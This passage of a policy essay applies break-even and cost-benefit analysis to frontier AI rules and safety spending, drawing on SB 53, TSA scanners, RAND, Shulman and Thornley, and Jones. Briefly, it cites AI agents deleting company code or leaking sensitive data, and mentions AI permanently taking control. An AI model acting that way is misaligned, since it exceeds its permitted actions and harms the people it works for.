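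The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier floor analysis, records other ways the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, thought the bill could hold back innovation. The group argued that companies would spend time and money on hypothetical dangers instead of real ones, and that vague definitions could drive development out of the state. Leaving California would not help a company much if it still wanted customers in New York, because the RAISE Act also covers models that operate there. The concern about vague definitions is more convincing, since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. A cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible, which would leave the public with less protection.

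Supporters reply that the duties are light and fall on few companies. In 2024 BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, one of which was the same 10^26 operations. Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic also supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise what many frontier developers already did.

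If companies already take most of the precautions SB 53 requires, those precautions belong in the baseline, and the law at first adds little cost or benefit. Anthropic argued that the baseline could get worse, because without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The main benefit of SB 53 would then be to prevent those cuts. This is plausible, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a law that required its competitors to do what it was already doing. Nobody estimated how many companies would have cut back without the law, or how soon.

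Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 53's revenue threshold would leave out small developers with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Smaller developers above the computing threshold do have to report incidents and publish basic information, but they don't need a framework. The objection has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that SB 53 burdens startups, because exempting smaller companies from the framework rules spares them the costs but also leaves their risks uncovered by those rules.

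The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and warned that a company could be fined $1m for a paperwork error. For a developer with just over $500m in annual revenue, that fine would be about 0.2% of the total. A fine of that size is unlikely to drive a company out of California, and may not be enough to make it follow an expensive safety plan.

A second state's law adds less compliance cost and less protection than the first. A developer that already complies with SB 53 can use much of the same framework in New York, where the main extra requirements are to report incidents faster, file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's budget. The New York law therefore adds little extra protection unless the Department of Financial Services uses its power to make stricter rules.

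## Break-even analysis of AI safety spending and rules

California's lawmakers weakened SB 53 without an estimate of how much protection the public would lose, and officials in Brussels and Washington had no such estimate for their own rules. Break-even analysis lets officials make some progress without one, because they only have to judge whether a rule could plausibly reduce risk enough to cover its costs.

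### The calculation

For a rule meant to prevent one kind of event, the formula is:

required cut in annual probability = (annual cost − other annual benefits) ÷ loss if the event occurs

The hypothetical safety rule from the first section costs $200m a year and brings $50m of ordinary benefits, so its reduction in catastrophic risk has to be worth at least $150m a year. Since the catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual probability by 0.015 percentage points ($150m divided by $1 trillion). If the baseline probability is 0.1% a year, the rule has to cut it to 0.085%, a 15% reduction. If the baseline is 0.3%, a 5% reduction is enough.

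The baseline probability does not appear in the formula, so experts who disagree about it can still agree on the required cut. But a rule can't remove more risk than there is. Anyone who thinks the baseline is below 0.015% should therefore reject the rule on these figures, however well it works. For everyone else, the answer depends on how much of the risk the rule removes:

| Share of the risk removed | Lowest baseline probability at which the rule pays |
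|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% a year |
| 10% | 0.15% a year |
| 25% | 0.06% a year |
| 50% | 0.03% a year |
| 100% | 0.015% a year |

A minister who expects the rule to prevent about a quarter of catastrophes only has to decide whether the yearly chance of one is above or below 0.06%. That is only a little easier than estimating the chance from scratch.

### Airport body scanners

American officials have used break-even analysis for terrorism, which poses some of the same difficulties as AI. Attacks are rare, and the people planning them change their methods. One example is *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), a rule on body scanners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. The scanners can reveal explosives that metal detectors miss. TSA issued the rule after a federal appeals court ordered it to consult the public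 about the scanners, which it was already using.

At first, TSA said little about how much the scanners reduced the risk. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that an earlier TSA analysis relied on "unsubstantiated claims, anecdotal evidence, and broad reference to classified reports", and that TSA had not even done a break-even analysis.

TSA's break-even analysis for the final rule compared the yearly cost of the scanners with the direct cost of a successful attack on aircraft of different sizes. According to GAO, TSA found that the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years to break even. The shorter interval applies to the smallest aircraft, because the scanners would have to prevent less damaging attacks more often to justify the same spending.

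These intervals allow a rough estimate of the losses. GAO gives the total cost from 2008 to 2014 as $1,439m, an average of about $206m a year. If TSA used a similar yearly cost in its break-even analysis, the intervals imply a loss of about $1.1bn for the smallest aircraft and $4.8bn for the largest. At $10m per death, those losses equal about 110 and 480 deaths, which is reasonable for a range of passenger planes.

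TSA left out indirect losses, such as the damage to the economy if people stop flying. If these were as large as the direct losses, the scanners would have to prevent an attack only once every 10.5 to 47 years to break even. Leaving them out made the scanners look worse, so TSA could reasonably treat its intervals as cautious on this point.

Officials then had to judge whether the scanners were likely to prevent attacks that often. In December 2001 a man tried to set off explosives in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and in December 2009 another man tried the same with explosives in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. Both bombs failed, and neither man had gone through a TSA checkpoint to board. On that record, an attack from a US airport every five years seems too frequent, but one every 23 years is possible. Security at US airports may also have deterred attackers,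 so the lack of attempts there does not prove that the scanners were unnecessary.

### What Mueller and Stewart objected to

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have long argued that governments overspend on counterterrorism. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a Cato Institute comment on TSA's proposal, wrote that independent studies had found the body scanners "fail overwhelmingly to reduce risk enough to justify their costs". They also argued that secrecy did not prevent a proper analysis, since TSA could publish its costs and benefits without revealing technical details or threat intelligence.

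Stewart and Mueller had done one such study themselves in 2011. They expected the scanners to cost $1.2bn a year, and assumed that a successful attack would cost between $2bn and $50bn and that the scanners would reduce the risk by 5–10%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a $26bn loss and a 7.5% reduction, the scanners would save an average of $1.95bn for every attack that would otherwise have gone ahead. They would therefore cover their cost if there were about 0.6 such attacks a year. Stewart and Mueller concluded that more than one attack every two years would have to start at a US airport for the scanners to be worth their cost.

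They assumed a much larger loss than TSA did, which should have made the scanners easier to justify. Their result was still less favorable to the scanners, partly because their yearly cost was about six times as high and partly because they attributed only a small part of the protection to the scanners. A bomber also has to avoid the police and intelligence services, build a bomb that works, and set it off before other passengers intervene. A scanner adds protection only when none of these other obstacles would have stopped the attack.

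TSA's intervals count only the attacks that the scanners prevent. If the scanners stop one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, there would have to be ten such attacks for each one prevented. To break even, these attacks would have to occur about every six months for the smallest aircraft and every 28 months for the largest. Preventing one attack every 23.5 years might therefore require attackers to get past every other defence about ten times in that period.

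The objection is strong, but it depends on the 5–10% figure, which is itself a judgment. It also applies to AI rules, because officials should not credit a rule with preventing dangers that developers' own tests would have caught anyway.

The scanners also had costs that are hard to value, such as the loss of privacy. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to the rule brought largely on privacy grounds. If 700 million passengers a year would each pay ten cents to avoid a scan, the yearly cost rises by $70m, and the scanners have to prevent attacks about a third more often to break even.

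Break-even analysis works well when only one important quantity is unknown. Frontier AI rules usually involve at least two, because a rule may also delay useful products. If delays caused by the invented rule led to losses of $1bn a year, its net cost would rise from $150m to $1.15bn, and the required cut in risk would rise from 0.015 to 0.115 percentage points. That is more than a baseline risk of 0.1%, so the rule would fail to break even if it removed all the risk.

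### AI incidents of different sizes

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, an American research organisation, applied break-even reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). According to RAND's online listing of the report, they examined "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

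*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes scenarios of what AI might do, modeled on cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters. Their costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, but all of them fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

The size of the event makes a great difference to what officials can check. Applied to the invented rule, with its net cost of $150m a year, the formula gives:

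| Loss from one event | Events the rule must prevent |
|---|---|
| $10m | 15 a year |
| $1bn | One every 6.7 years |
| $100bn | One every 667 years |
| $1 trillion | One every 6,667 years |
| $10 trillion | One every 66,667 years |

If the rule is meant to prevent $10m incidents, officials can count them. If there are only eight a year, the rule can't pay for itself by preventing them. If there are 200, officials could see within a few years whether the number was falling. They would need decades of data for $1bn incidents, the level at which property damage starts to count as catastrophic in California and New York, and no record could be long enough for $1 trillion incidents.

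Jackson expects smaller incidents to be common. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, because nobody can foresee every way that failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents, which can act on their own, to already complex systems. Jackson cites cases of agents deleting a company's code or leaking sensitive information. He argues that enough such incidents could cancel out much of AI's benefit, and in a bad case all of it.

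If Jackson is right, a rule may break even with a smaller reduction in catastrophic risk. If the hypothetical rule also prevented one $100m incident a year, its other benefits would rise to $150m and its net cost would fall to $50m. The required cut in the probability of a catastrophe would then fall to 0.005 percentage points, or 5% of a 0.1% baseline. But the same precautions may not prevent both catastrophes and smaller incidents. For example, testing whether a model will help someone make a virus does little to stop an agent from deleting a database.

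### Preparing for a catastrophe instead of preventing it

Jackson and Frelinger considered mitigation and response as well as prevention. These measures reduce the damage from an event without making it less likely, so they need a different formula:

required annual probability = (annual cost − other annual benefits) ÷ reduction in the loss

Suppose a government spends a net $150m a year on preparations that would reduce a $1 trillion loss by a tenth, or $100bn. The spending at least breaks even if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 0.15% or more. Analysts still have to judge whether the baseline probability is that high.

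Preparations for an AI catastrophe can also help in other emergencies, but the formula leaves out this benefit unless officials account for it. For example, a stock of protective equipment bought in case AI helps someone release a virus would also be useful in a natural pandemic. Because natural pandemics have a historical record, officials can estimate that benefit and subtract it from the cost. If it came to $100m a year, the required probability in this example would fall from 0.15% to 0.05%.

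Jackson also thinks a country that recovers quickly from AI incidents could eventually gain more commercially from the technology than one that developed it first but suffered heavier losses. This is plausible but hard to include in an assessment, because the benefit depends on how other countries cope. It is also mostly a gain relative to competitors, which may matter more to a government than it should to the world as a whole.

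### A $10 billion research programme

Governments can also pay for research that makes AI safer. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) examines a $10bn programme of this kind. Research spending is harder to assess than a rule's yearly cost, because the money is spent up front and the benefits may last one year or fifty.

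Suppose a government spends the whole $10bn at once, the research starts to reduce risk a year later, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. At a 3% discount rate, the spending is equivalent to about $1.17bn a year for ten years or $510m a year for thirty.

| How long the results stay useful | Required cut a year | Share of a 0.1% baseline | Share of a 0.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.117 percentage points | 117% | 39% |
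| 30 years | 0.051 percentage points | 51% | 17% |

If the results last ten years and the baseline risk is 0.1%, the programme can't break even by preventing the catastrophe, because it would have to reduce the risk by more than 100%. If they last thirty years and the baseline is 0.3%, it has to remove about a sixth of the risk. Ten years is a long time for a safety technique to stay useful, given how fast AI models change, although some research, such as work on how to verify that software does what it should, might last much longer.

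Safety research also has ordinary benefits, since companies will pay for AI that makes fewer mistakes. If the programme brought $600m a year of these benefits for ten years, the cut in risk needed to break even would fall by about half, to 0.057 percentage points. Officials should count only results that would not have appeared without the programme, or would have appeared much later. They also have to assume that developers will use those results, which is more likely if the safer method is cheap.

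### Judging whether a rule could remove enough risk

Once officials know how much a policy must reduce the risk to break even, someone still has to judge whether that reduction is realistic. Few people have an intuitive sense of 0.015 percentage points, but they can judge the claim better by breaking it into steps.

Take the invented rule with a baseline of 0.1%, so that it has to remove 15% of the risk. Suppose 80% of the risk comes from models that the rule covers. The required tests find the dangerous capability in half of those cases, and the developer's fix then works 40% of the time. Multiplying the three gives the share of the risk removed:

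0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%

The rule passes by one percentage point. If the tests find the problem in only 40% of cases, the share falls to 12.8% and the rule fails. (The sum counts only problems that the developer would have missed or ignored without the rule.)

All three numbers are still guesses, but people can collect evidence on them. Officials can count how many developers the rule covers. Researchers can hide a dangerous capability in a model and see how often testers find it, or check how long it takes outsiders to get around a fix. This evidence can't show how often real catastrophes would follow the same path, but critics can at least object to a particular step.

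Officials also have to consider whether the rule will last. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a survey in early 2025 in which 24 US-based experts rated 11 categories of measures over three rounds. The experts had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the survey went on. Their ratings suggest that officials should not assume a law will pass in its original form and stay in force. The ratings do not estimate how much risk each measure would remove, since a measure that is hard to pass could still work very well.

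If a government drops a rule halfway through its expected life, the rule loses about half of its benefits. It also stops costing money, so its break-even point changes less than it would if only the benefits stopped. The main exception is money that companies spend in advance. Any company that prepared early for the Diffusion rule spent money that bought very little protection.

A rule could also increase the risk, for instance by moving development to a less careful company. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it lowers the yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points and a 20% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected cut is:

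(0.8 × 0.02) − (0.2 × 0.02) = 0.012 percentage points

The rule needs 0.015, so it fails, even though it would most likely work well enough to pass. An official who considers only the intended effect would miss that it fails.

### How the assumed loss can decide the answer

The required cut in risk gets smaller as the assumed loss gets larger, so anyone who wants a rule to pass can assume a worse catastrophe. If officials valued each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives at $10m, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. The hypothetical rule would then pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of extinction by about one in 530 million. A rule with a net cost a hundred times higher would need to lower it by only about one in 5 million.

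Nobody could show whether a rule achieves such a tiny cut in probability. It would also be easy to invent a way for the rule to raise the probability by the same amount, which by the same reasoning would be enough to reject it. Break-even analysis is of little use here because it gives a precise threshold, but nobody has any idea which side of it the rule is on.

Officials can also make the opposite mistake. If they assume that the worst event would cost $1bn, the hypothetical rule has to lower the event's yearly probability by 15 percentage points to break even, which is more than most rules could achieve. The result of an assessment that gives only one loss figure therefore depends more on who chose the figure than on the rule.

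Officials can limit the problem by giving the required cut in risk for several sizes of loss and describing a specific event for each, as TSA did with aircraft of different sizes. A $10bn loss might be a cyber attack that closes hospitals for a week, and a $1 trillion loss a moderately severe pandemic. Officials should also explain how the rule would interrupt each event, which is close to what Phillips-Robins asks for, a plausible case made in words. If the rule passes the break-even test only at the largest loss, and the explanation for that event is the weakest, the minister should know that before deciding.

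### Comparing alternatives

Governments rarely choose between one rule and nothing. Suppose officials are comparing three alternatives for preventing the same $1 trillion catastrophe:

| Alternative | Net cost a year | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government | $10m | 0.001 percentage points |
| Required safety tests | $150m | 0.015 percentage points |
| Tests, licences and outside audits | $900m | 0.09 percentage points |

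The required cut in risk rises in proportion to the cost, so comparing the totals in this table isn't enough to identify the best alternative. It is more useful to assess each increase in cost separately. Adding licences and audits to the tests costs another $750m a year, so with a $1 trillion loss they have to remove another 0.075 percentage points of risk to break even. If the baseline is 0.1% and the tests already remove 0.03 points, only 0.07 points remain, so the licences and audits couldn't break even if they removed all the remaining risk. With a $10 trillion loss they would need to remove only 0.0075 points, and could easily break even.

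California's lawmakers could have done a break-even analysis when they removed the independent audits from SB 53. Suppose ten developers would each have paid $1m a year for an audit, for a total of $10m. The audits would have broken even if they lowered the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. Lawmakers might still have doubted that an auditor could manage that, but they would have been discussing what the audits would add instead of only whether companies objected to them.

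If one method of checking a model is cheaper than another and finds the same problems or more, it is better whatever the probability and size of the catastrophe.

A government that can choose only one alternative should choose the one with the largest net benefit, even if another clears its threshold by a wider margin. Suppose the reports lower the probability by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth $50m a year, and the tests lower it by 0.03 points, which is worth $300m. The reports achieve five times their required cut, while the tests achieve twice theirs. But the tests leave a net benefit of $150m a year, compared with $40m for the reports, so the government should choose the tests.

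Break-even analysis is least helpful when the alternatives address different dangers. For example, two rules might each cost a net $100m a year. To break even, one has to prevent a $10bn cyber attack once a century, and the other a $1 trillion pandemic once every 10,000 years. The pandemic rule needs a cut in annual probability only a hundredth as large, but pandemics on that scale may also be far rarer than the cyber attacks, so it isn't necessarily the better choice. A government choosing between the rules has to estimate how likely each event is and how much of the risk each rule would remove.

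## Putting a money value on an AI catastrophe

In a break-even analysis, officials leave one number unestimated and judge whether it is above or below the break-even point. A few researchers have instead estimated every number, including the probability of a catastrophe and how much spending could reduce it. They conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention than they do now, but this conclusion depends heavily on the numbers with the least evidence.

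### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assess a ten-year programme for the US government to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They start with the cost:

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences, based on the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4bn |
| A network that monitors rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4bn |
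| Support for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10bn |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10bn |
| Total | $319.6bn |

They round the total up to $400bn to be cautious.

To estimate the benefit, they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive during the decade, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one. They assume that the programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The rest is arithmetic:

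- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points (0.1 × 5/9).
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7m a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646bn.

The programme therefore brings a net benefit of $246bn. Each dollar spent buys about $1.60 of benefits.

Most of these choices make the programme look less worthwhile. The $7m value of a life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and its main figure was $11.8m. The 7% discount rate is the highest the White House asked agencies to use, and Shulman and Thornley apply it as if the government paid the whole cost on the first day and got no benefit until the last. They also leave out foreign lives and smaller disasters. With a value of $11.8m per life, a 3% discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5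 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The estimated cut in risk has much weaker support than the official values. For the baseline, Shulman and Thornley use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade, so the programme has to remove roughly a twentieth of it. To show that this is plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. If the programme prevented a catastrophe in only one world in 2,000, the benefit would be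 $323bn and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

The calculation also contains little that is specific to AI. Pandemic measures account for about 94% of the itemised cost and AI measures for about 3%, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the reduction in risk comes from each. On their figures, the $10bn for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000.

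The argument for the pandemic measures is stronger. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. The 1% is based on past pandemics, so nobody has to guess the probability of an unprecedented event. The same argument can't be made for AI, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened.

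Ord's 10% for AI also measures something slightly different, namely the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That would include AI systems taking permanent control but leaving most people alive, even though 5 billion people would not have died.

The same calculation gives a much lower benefit for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a life at roughly £2m, so the same cut in risk would be worth about £75bn to Britain alone before discounting, a fraction of the programme's cost. Most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to people in other countries, so governments that count only their own citizens will spend too little unless they share the cost. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile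 for a group of countries.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and asks how much it would be best to spend. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. If a life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

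In the model, society divides its income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* for a period of several years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Society chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing people get from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives, and *β* discounts that value to the present. Spending is optimal when another dollar of consumption would be worth as much as the safety that dollar could buy.

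Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m–15m |
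| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending rises to 23.2% of GDP if the risk starts at 2%, and falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

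Jones then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones telling Stanford's business school that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310bn a year.

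### A problem with the 15.8%

The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same March 2025 draft. Jones calculates that people would give up about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. The baseline spending would total 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that amount, and eliminate only two-thirds of the risk.

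The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but the formula compares it with one year of sacrifice, although people would make that sacrifice for ten years. Correcting this means dividing the value of life by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten because the formula multiplies the two. The 1% baseline would then give the result Jones reports for a 0.1% risk, which is to spend nothing. The 8.3% of GDP he recommends for a 0.5% risk would apply to a 5% risk. The simulations use the same formula, so their 8.1% average is presumably too high as well.

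A corrected answer of zero would still be a poor reason to cut AI safety research. Jones assumes that removing half the removable risk would take a whole year's GDP, and that the first few billion dollars are hardly more effective than the next few. In practice, governments can start with the cheapest and most promising projects. In Shulman and Thornley's analysis, spending $400bn, about 1.3% of one year's GDP, lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would lower it by about 0.0045 percentage points. Part of this 22-fold gap arises because Shulman and Thornley cover three dangers and Jones covers one. The rest comes from a disagreement about how well safety spending works, which neither side has the measurements to settle.

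### Whether a value for small risks fits a catastrophe

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, so critics doubt that it applies when billions of people might die together. The size of the individual risk is not much of a problem for Shulman and Thornley, because their programme lowers each American's risk of dying by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, and researchers often ask people what they would pay to lower that risk by 0.01 points in one year.

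Many people could not pay the $100,000 that Jones starts from, and those who could would have to give up a lot to do so. Jones's full model allows for this by assuming that a dollar matters more to people as they get poorer. If their consumption halves, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them.

Preventing everyone from dying at once is harder to value than preventing individual deaths. Someone who pays extra for a safer car expects their children, town and country to carry on even if they die. Nobody sells protection against losing all of those together, so we can't work out its value from what people buy. Most people would probably pay more for it than for protection against their own death alone. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths, because cancer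 is a worse way to die. They suggest that the same applies to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

But another common method gives a lower value, which can be enough to make the programme fail. Health economists often value a treatment by the years of healthy life it adds, and American researchers have long used a threshold of $50,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley argue that inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would raise this to more than $100,000. At $100,000, the programme's benefit is about $412bn, so it barely passes. At $50,000, the benefit is about $206bn and the programme as a whole fails, although they believe many individual measures would still be worthwhile.

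### Discounting and future people

Over a decade, the discount rate matters less than how much the programme reduces the risk. Lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raises the programme's benefit from $646bn to about $945bn. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over which rate to use, though the rate matters far more for harms fifty years away.

Counting future people makes a much larger difference. If another trillion people could live, and each of their lives counted as much as a present one, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth as much as saving one person today. A government that accepted this would have to demand enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never tolerate such a policy, and they do not rely on valuing future lives this way. They estimate that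 about 80% of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. The benefit is still $517bn when only those people are counted.

Cost-benefit analysis can give some weight to future generations. It measures what people are willing to pay, and some people will pay for things that mostly help their descendants, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Governments can include that amount without deciding what a future life is worth, but future people then count only as much as present people care about them.

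In Jones's model, even modest concern for the future greatly increases recommended spending. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises it from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Jones values each member of that generation at twice an average living American, who is about 40 and has already lived half a life. The same units problem affects both figures, so the near-doubling is only a rough guide.

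### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's finding that an expected loss can be infinite is called the dismal theorem. He developed it for climate change by combining two ideas. The first is that a dollar is worth more to people as they get poorer. Under Jones's assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99%. The second is that people with little data can't rule out extreme outcomes. They have to estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as the average, and the uncertainty in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more probable in their estimates. If the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability of disaster falls, each worse outcome adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

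A simpler example, with losses in money alone, shows what happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a loss of at least $1bn, and that the chance falls only tenfold each time the loss grows a hundredfold. A loss of at least $100bn then has a 0.1% chance and a loss of at least $10 trillion a 0.01% chance. The expected loss depends almost entirely on where the list stops:

| Largest possible loss | Expected loss a year |
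|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $2bn |
| $1 quadrillion | $20bn |
| $80 quadrillion | $179bn |
| No limit | Infinite |

The last finite row gives the cost of human extinction, with each person alive valued at $10m. More data on $1bn losses would improve the estimate of how often they happen, but would help little in estimating the largest possible loss.

One main reply is that the tails need not be that fat. If the chance of a loss fell a thousandfold for each hundredfold increase in its size, the expected loss would be finite. The other, from Phillips-Robins, is that extinction limits the loss, though the expected loss then depends on where the analyst puts the limit.

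Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, avoid an infinite loss by setting an upper limit on it. They treat the worst case as the death of people now alive and give each life a fixed value. This is a reasonable way to make the problem manageable, but it is an assumption, and including future generations would raise the limit.

### Very small probabilities

Even with a limit on losses, an analyst can get almost any answer by inventing a small enough probability of a large enough disaster. The calculations above are less open to this than critics sometimes suggest, because risks of 1% or 2% a decade are not tiny and the limit restricts how much a very small probability can add. At $7m each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is an expected loss of only about $2.3m.

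When officials divide a programme into projects, they again face claimed risk reductions that are too small to verify. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, any project that lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by one in a million is worth about $1.3bn before discounting. A project's backers could simply claim that reduction, and no one could prove them wrong. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction from a whole programme is at least large enough for people to debate which disasters the programme would stop.

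### Asking experts

The most common source of numbers is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists to estimate probabilities. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers answered questions about existential risk. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the averages were above 10%.

These answers show that concern is widespread among people who know the technology, but they are much weaker as measurements of how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording changed researchers' answers in implausible ways. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting what society will do with them. Forecasters have struggled to predict even technical progress. On two of four AI benchmarks, the best results in June 2022 fell outside the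 range that forecasters had given a 90% chance ten months earlier.

Officials also can't put the survey's 5% directly into Jones's model, because the model needs the risk of extinction over about ten years. Surveys often ask about a much longer period, and some include outcomes in which people permanently lose control but survive. With the units corrected, raising the risk from 1% to 5% raises the model's recommended spending from nothing to about 8% of GDP a year, so the survey question needs to match the model closely.

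Breaking the estimate into parts makes disagreements easier to find. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe. A reader who thinks human-level AI is almost certain by then, but accepts the 20% figure, would put the risk at nearly 20%.

Officials sometimes don't need to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that wants to give more computing power to safety research and must take it either from customers or from work on more capable AI. Gan runs the model with a 75% chance of catastrophe and again with 25%, and describes both figures as judgments, not estimates. Under the same limit on lost customer services, extra safety research early on lowers the 75% chance to 51% and the 25% chance to 14%. In both cases,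 it becomes better to take computing power from customers than from capability work at the same point.

### What insurers can price

Insurers lose money if they get probabilities wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful that survey respondents lack. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews how well they have priced earlier catastrophes. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

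Insurers' best result in pricing risk was in nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest official report estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Insurers have also priced cyber attacks fairly well. In 2017, the year of two major international attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums.

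Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not thought about than with those they had. Before 11 September 2001, they typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Frontier AI poses some dangers of each type, and insurers are likely to be most wrong about the ones nobody has described.

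Insurers also cap their payouts, so their prices reveal little about the worst outcomes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer AI developers catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums, so those prices would imply expected claims of very roughly 2–6% of the maximum each year. But a company with $300m of cover would receive the same payment after a $300m accident as after a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the relative likelihood of the two can't be inferred from the price.

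Trout wants governments to require the leading developers to carry about $2bn or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, probably through an insurer the industry owns jointly. That insurer would have a strong reason to study the risks closely. But $2bn would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss.

### Writing the disaster first

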